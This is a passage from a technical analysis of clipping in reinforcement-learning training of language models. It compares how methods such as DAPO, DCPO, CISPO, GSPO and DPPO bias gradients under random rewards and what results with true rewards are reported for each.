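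If an unlikely token's log-ratio is again normally distributed around zero, the downward pushes compare with the upward ones as follows:

| Standard deviation of the log-ratio | Limits 0.8 and 1.2 | Limits 0.8 and 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |

With little noise, *DAPO*'s limits almost exactly balance the pushes. With more noise, they leave most of the imbalance in place. For a standard deviation s, the pushes balance when

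log(1 + ε_high) = −log(1 − ε_low) + 2s²

With a lower limit of 0.8, this gives an upper limit of 1.275 for s = 0.1 and 1.50 for s = 0.3. More updates per batch spread the ratios further, so no fixed upper limit is right for every training schedule.

With true rewards, raising the upper clipping limit increased entropy in *DAPO*'s experiments and improved the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%. All of *DAPO*'s changes together improved the score from 30% to 50%. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that the upper clip still often removes gradients at high-entropy positions under *DAPO*'s limits. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a Chinese company's open reasoning model, found the higher limit less effective in its own setup, which used 16 updates per batch.

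### Removing one side

Park and colleagues went further and removed each clip completely, one at a time. Under random rewards, removing the upper clip leaves only the upward pushes, and removing the lower clip leaves only the downward pushes.

They ran this comparison with true rewards, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on *DAPO*'s mathematics problems and testing it on four benchmarks. They sampled 32 answers to each problem and measured both pass@32 and mean@32, the average accuracy of all 32. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across three runs, each averaged over three late checkpoints:

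| Clipping | Pass@32, all benchmarks | Mean@32, all benchmarks | Pass@32, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clips, ε = 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 | 26.3% ± 4.4 |
| No upper clip | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 | 38.2% ± 2.5 |
| No lower clip | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 | 24.9% ± 7.0 |

Removing the upper clip made the model more likely to find a correct answer in 32 attempts, but barely changed how often a single attempt succeeded. If we treat the runs as independent, the 5-point gain is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive with only three runs per setting. The gain on AIME 2024 is clearer, at about four standard errors. The 3.3-point loss from removing the lower clip is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

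Removing either clip may also have made training less stable. On MATH-500, the standard deviation of mean@32 was 2.0 points with both clips, 11.0 without the upper clip, and 12.5 without the lower clip. At least one run in each one-clip setting probably went badly.

The effect on entropy also depends on the reward. Without the upper clip, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under true ones, because true rewards themselves concentrate the policy on successful answers. Tightening the lower clip can raise entropy too much. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with true rewards, entropy exploded at ε_low = 0.1 but not at 0.15, with all three upper limits they tried.

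*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with true rewards and removed the clipping limits only for tokens with an old probability below 0.1. Removing just the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing just the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell. Removing both worked best, and it also makes the bias zero for these tokens. Since most clipped tokens in the baseline had probabilities below about 0.15, much of the total bias should disappear.

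### Limits that depend on the token's probability

*DCPO* keeps the clip but gives unlikely tokens more room. Instead of limiting how far the ratio moves from 1, it limits that distance multiplied by the token's current probability:

|ρ − 1|·π ≤ ε

Since π = ρ·π_old, solving for ρ gives an upper limit of

½ + ½·√(1 + 4ε_high/π_old)

and a lower limit of

½ + ½·√(max(1 − 4ε_low/π_old, 0))

With ε = 0.2 on both sides, chosen here for comparison, the limits are:

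| Old probability | Standard limits | *DCPO* limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.50 to 3.70 |
| 0.13 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.50 to 1.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.50 to 1.31 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.62 to 1.20 |

The formula −μ·D(ρ) still holds, with D measured from the new limits. The bias therefore still exists in principle, but the probability of a token at 0.02 has to halve or almost quadruple before the bias has any effect. On a log scale, the lower limit is also much closer to the token's starting probability than the upper limit is, so the small remaining bias should mostly make unlikely tokens more likely.

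In training with true rewards, *DCPO* clipped about a tenth as many tokens as GRPO or *DAPO*. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 45.2% on three competition benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for GRPO and 42.4% for *DAPO*. The full method also changes how it calculates advantages and averages the loss, so the gain can't be attributed to the new limits alone. In a separate test that changed only the limits, the model still beat both baselines. The results table doesn't include the spread across runs.

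### Keeping every token's gradient

*MiniMax-M1* introduced a method called CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), where "IS" stands for importance sampling. MiniMax found that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" were rare in the base model, quickly reached high ratios, and lost their gradients after the first update on a batch. CISPO caps the ratio and uses it only as a weight:

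gradient = clip(ρ)·A·∇ log π

The trainer treats clip(ρ) as a constant, so a token beyond the cap still contributes, just with a limited weight. As *DISPO* (2026) points out, CISPO applies the same limits to correct and incorrect responses. The weight therefore doesn't depend on the sign of the advantage, and under random rewards the expected gradient is

E[A]·E[ clip(ρ)·∇ log π ] = 0

Of the methods that limit large ratios, this one removes the bias most cleanly, though it needs the same independence assumption as the original derivation. *MiniMax-M1* also gives a general version with an optional mask that drops the same gradients as PPO. Turning on this mask would bring the bias back.

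A method can keep some gradient from every token and still be biased. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes TOPR, which gives positive rewards a weight of 1 and weights negative rewards by the ratio, capped at 1. If a response has become half as likely, its positive rewards have a weight of 1 and its negative rewards a weight of 0.5. With group-centred random rewards, this difference would produce a net push towards making the response more likely.

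CISPO has a different bias when rewards are informative. Partway through a good solution, most continuations lead to above-average rewards, so their advantages share a positive component. This component would cancel out of the expected gradient if the ratios were uncapped, but CISPO caps them. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that more data can't remove the resulting drift because it is part of the expected update. Random rewards have no shared component, so training on them would not reveal the problem.

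Results for CISPO with true rewards conflict. In MiniMax's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched *DAPO*'s AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found CISPO largely insensitive to the choice of cap, whereas methods like *DAPO* were very sensitive to their upper limit. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter stability test described above, CISPO collapsed even sooner than training with uncapped ratios.

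Numerical precision may explain some of the difference. MiniMax had corrected a mismatch between its sampling and training programs, while the stability test used a low-precision number format to expose such problems.

### One ratio for the whole response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO; Zheng et al., 2025) replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the response, so the clip keeps or removes the gradient of the whole response. The limits are much tighter because averaging over many tokens makes the ratio vary less. *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) uses limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004, following verl's GSPO scripts.

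The formula still applies, with the response's ratio in place of the token's. On average, random rewards raise the probability of whole responses whose ratio has fallen below 0.9997 and lower the probability of those whose ratio is above 1.0004.

However, the upper limit is now almost always reachable. It is out of reach only when the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities is above 1/1.0004, or about 0.9996. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that means a total probability above about 0.67, which would be very unusual for a long solution. We can't tell from the algebra whether the remaining pushes would favour likely tokens, because a single response contains both likely and unlikely ones.

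GSPO also clips far more often than GRPO. *DCPO* reports that GSPO's clipping removed the gradients of more than 11% of tokens on average with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and more than 15% with Qwen2.5-14B. With true rewards, GSPO still scored somewhat higher than GRPO on both models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found GSPO robust to the choice of clipping limits, but several GSPO runs diverged midway through training.

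### Replacing the ratio test

Several papers from 2026 question whether the ratio is the right thing to limit. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, so the standard clip doesn't act, although almost a fifth of the total probability has moved. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, but very little probability has moved.

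It proposes Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which measures how far the distribution has moved. The simplest version clips when the sampled token's probability has changed by more than a threshold δ. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) rewrites this as an ordinary clip with limits of 1 ± δ/π_old, so the formula for the expected objective applies directly.

DPPO still removes only gradients that would move a token further away, so k₊ and k₋ still differ outside the limits. For example, with two options at 0.85 and 0.15 and δ = 0.1, the likely option falls to 0.75 when its logit drops by 0.64, but rises to 0.95 only when its logit increases by 1.21. Symmetric noise will therefore cross the lower limit more often, and the bias then pushes the likely option up and the unlikely one down. So DPPO should still favour the likely option, but only after about three times as much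 logit movement as the standard clip, which would act once the unlikely option's logit rose by 0.22.

In five large-scale experiments on AIME problems with true rewards, DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores than CISPO and GRPO with *DAPO*'s limits. Other methods refine the idea of limiting divergence. *BandPO* converts a divergence limit into ratio limits that depend on the token's probability, and *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises DPPO for using one threshold at every position in a response.

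Çağatan and colleagues remove the clip and add a quadratic penalty instead. Their objective for each token is

ρ·A − (|A|/2ε)·(ρ − 1)²

Under random rewards, the first term averages to zero. The average of |A| is 2μ, which leaves

−(μ/ε)·(ρ − 1)²

This objective has no flat region and pulls every ratio back to 1. With ε = 0.2, the pull at a ratio of 1.1 is as strong as the standard clip's pull outside its range. For an unlikely token whose log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, the net downward push is four to five times as strong as with the standard clip. Removing the clip therefore increases the bias for the same amount of noise. The penalty would also restrain the noise, so the difference in actual training might be smaller.

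With true rewards, this method matched GRPO's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks and was more stable when the trainer reused each batch. GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes through a batch and collapsed by 16 in most configurations.

Bai and colleagues correct the drift caused by capped weights and add a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the data. With random rewards, the penalty would still pull the model towards that policy, but the trainer would set the strength of the pull separately from the rewards.

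### Evidence from random rewards

Only the simplest of these changes have been tested with random rewards. Shao and colleagues tried one update per batch and no clip, and Chen and colleagues also trained without a clip. Park and colleagues varied both limits but measured only entropy. Wu and colleagues saw gains with an upper limit of 1.28 but did not compare it with 1.2. There appear to be no published random-reward runs with DCPO, CISPO, GSPO, DPPO or the quadratic penalty, so the predictions for these methods come from the algebra alone.

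Comparing CISPO with the quadratic penalty would test whether clipping bias causes the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both methods allow several updates per batch and limit the influence of large ratios, but under random rewards CISPO has no bias and the quadratic penalty has a strong one. If the bias causes the gains, the average gain should disappear with CISPO and persist with the penalty. The runs would need several seeds and a check that CISPO remained stable, since a collapse would also erase the gain.
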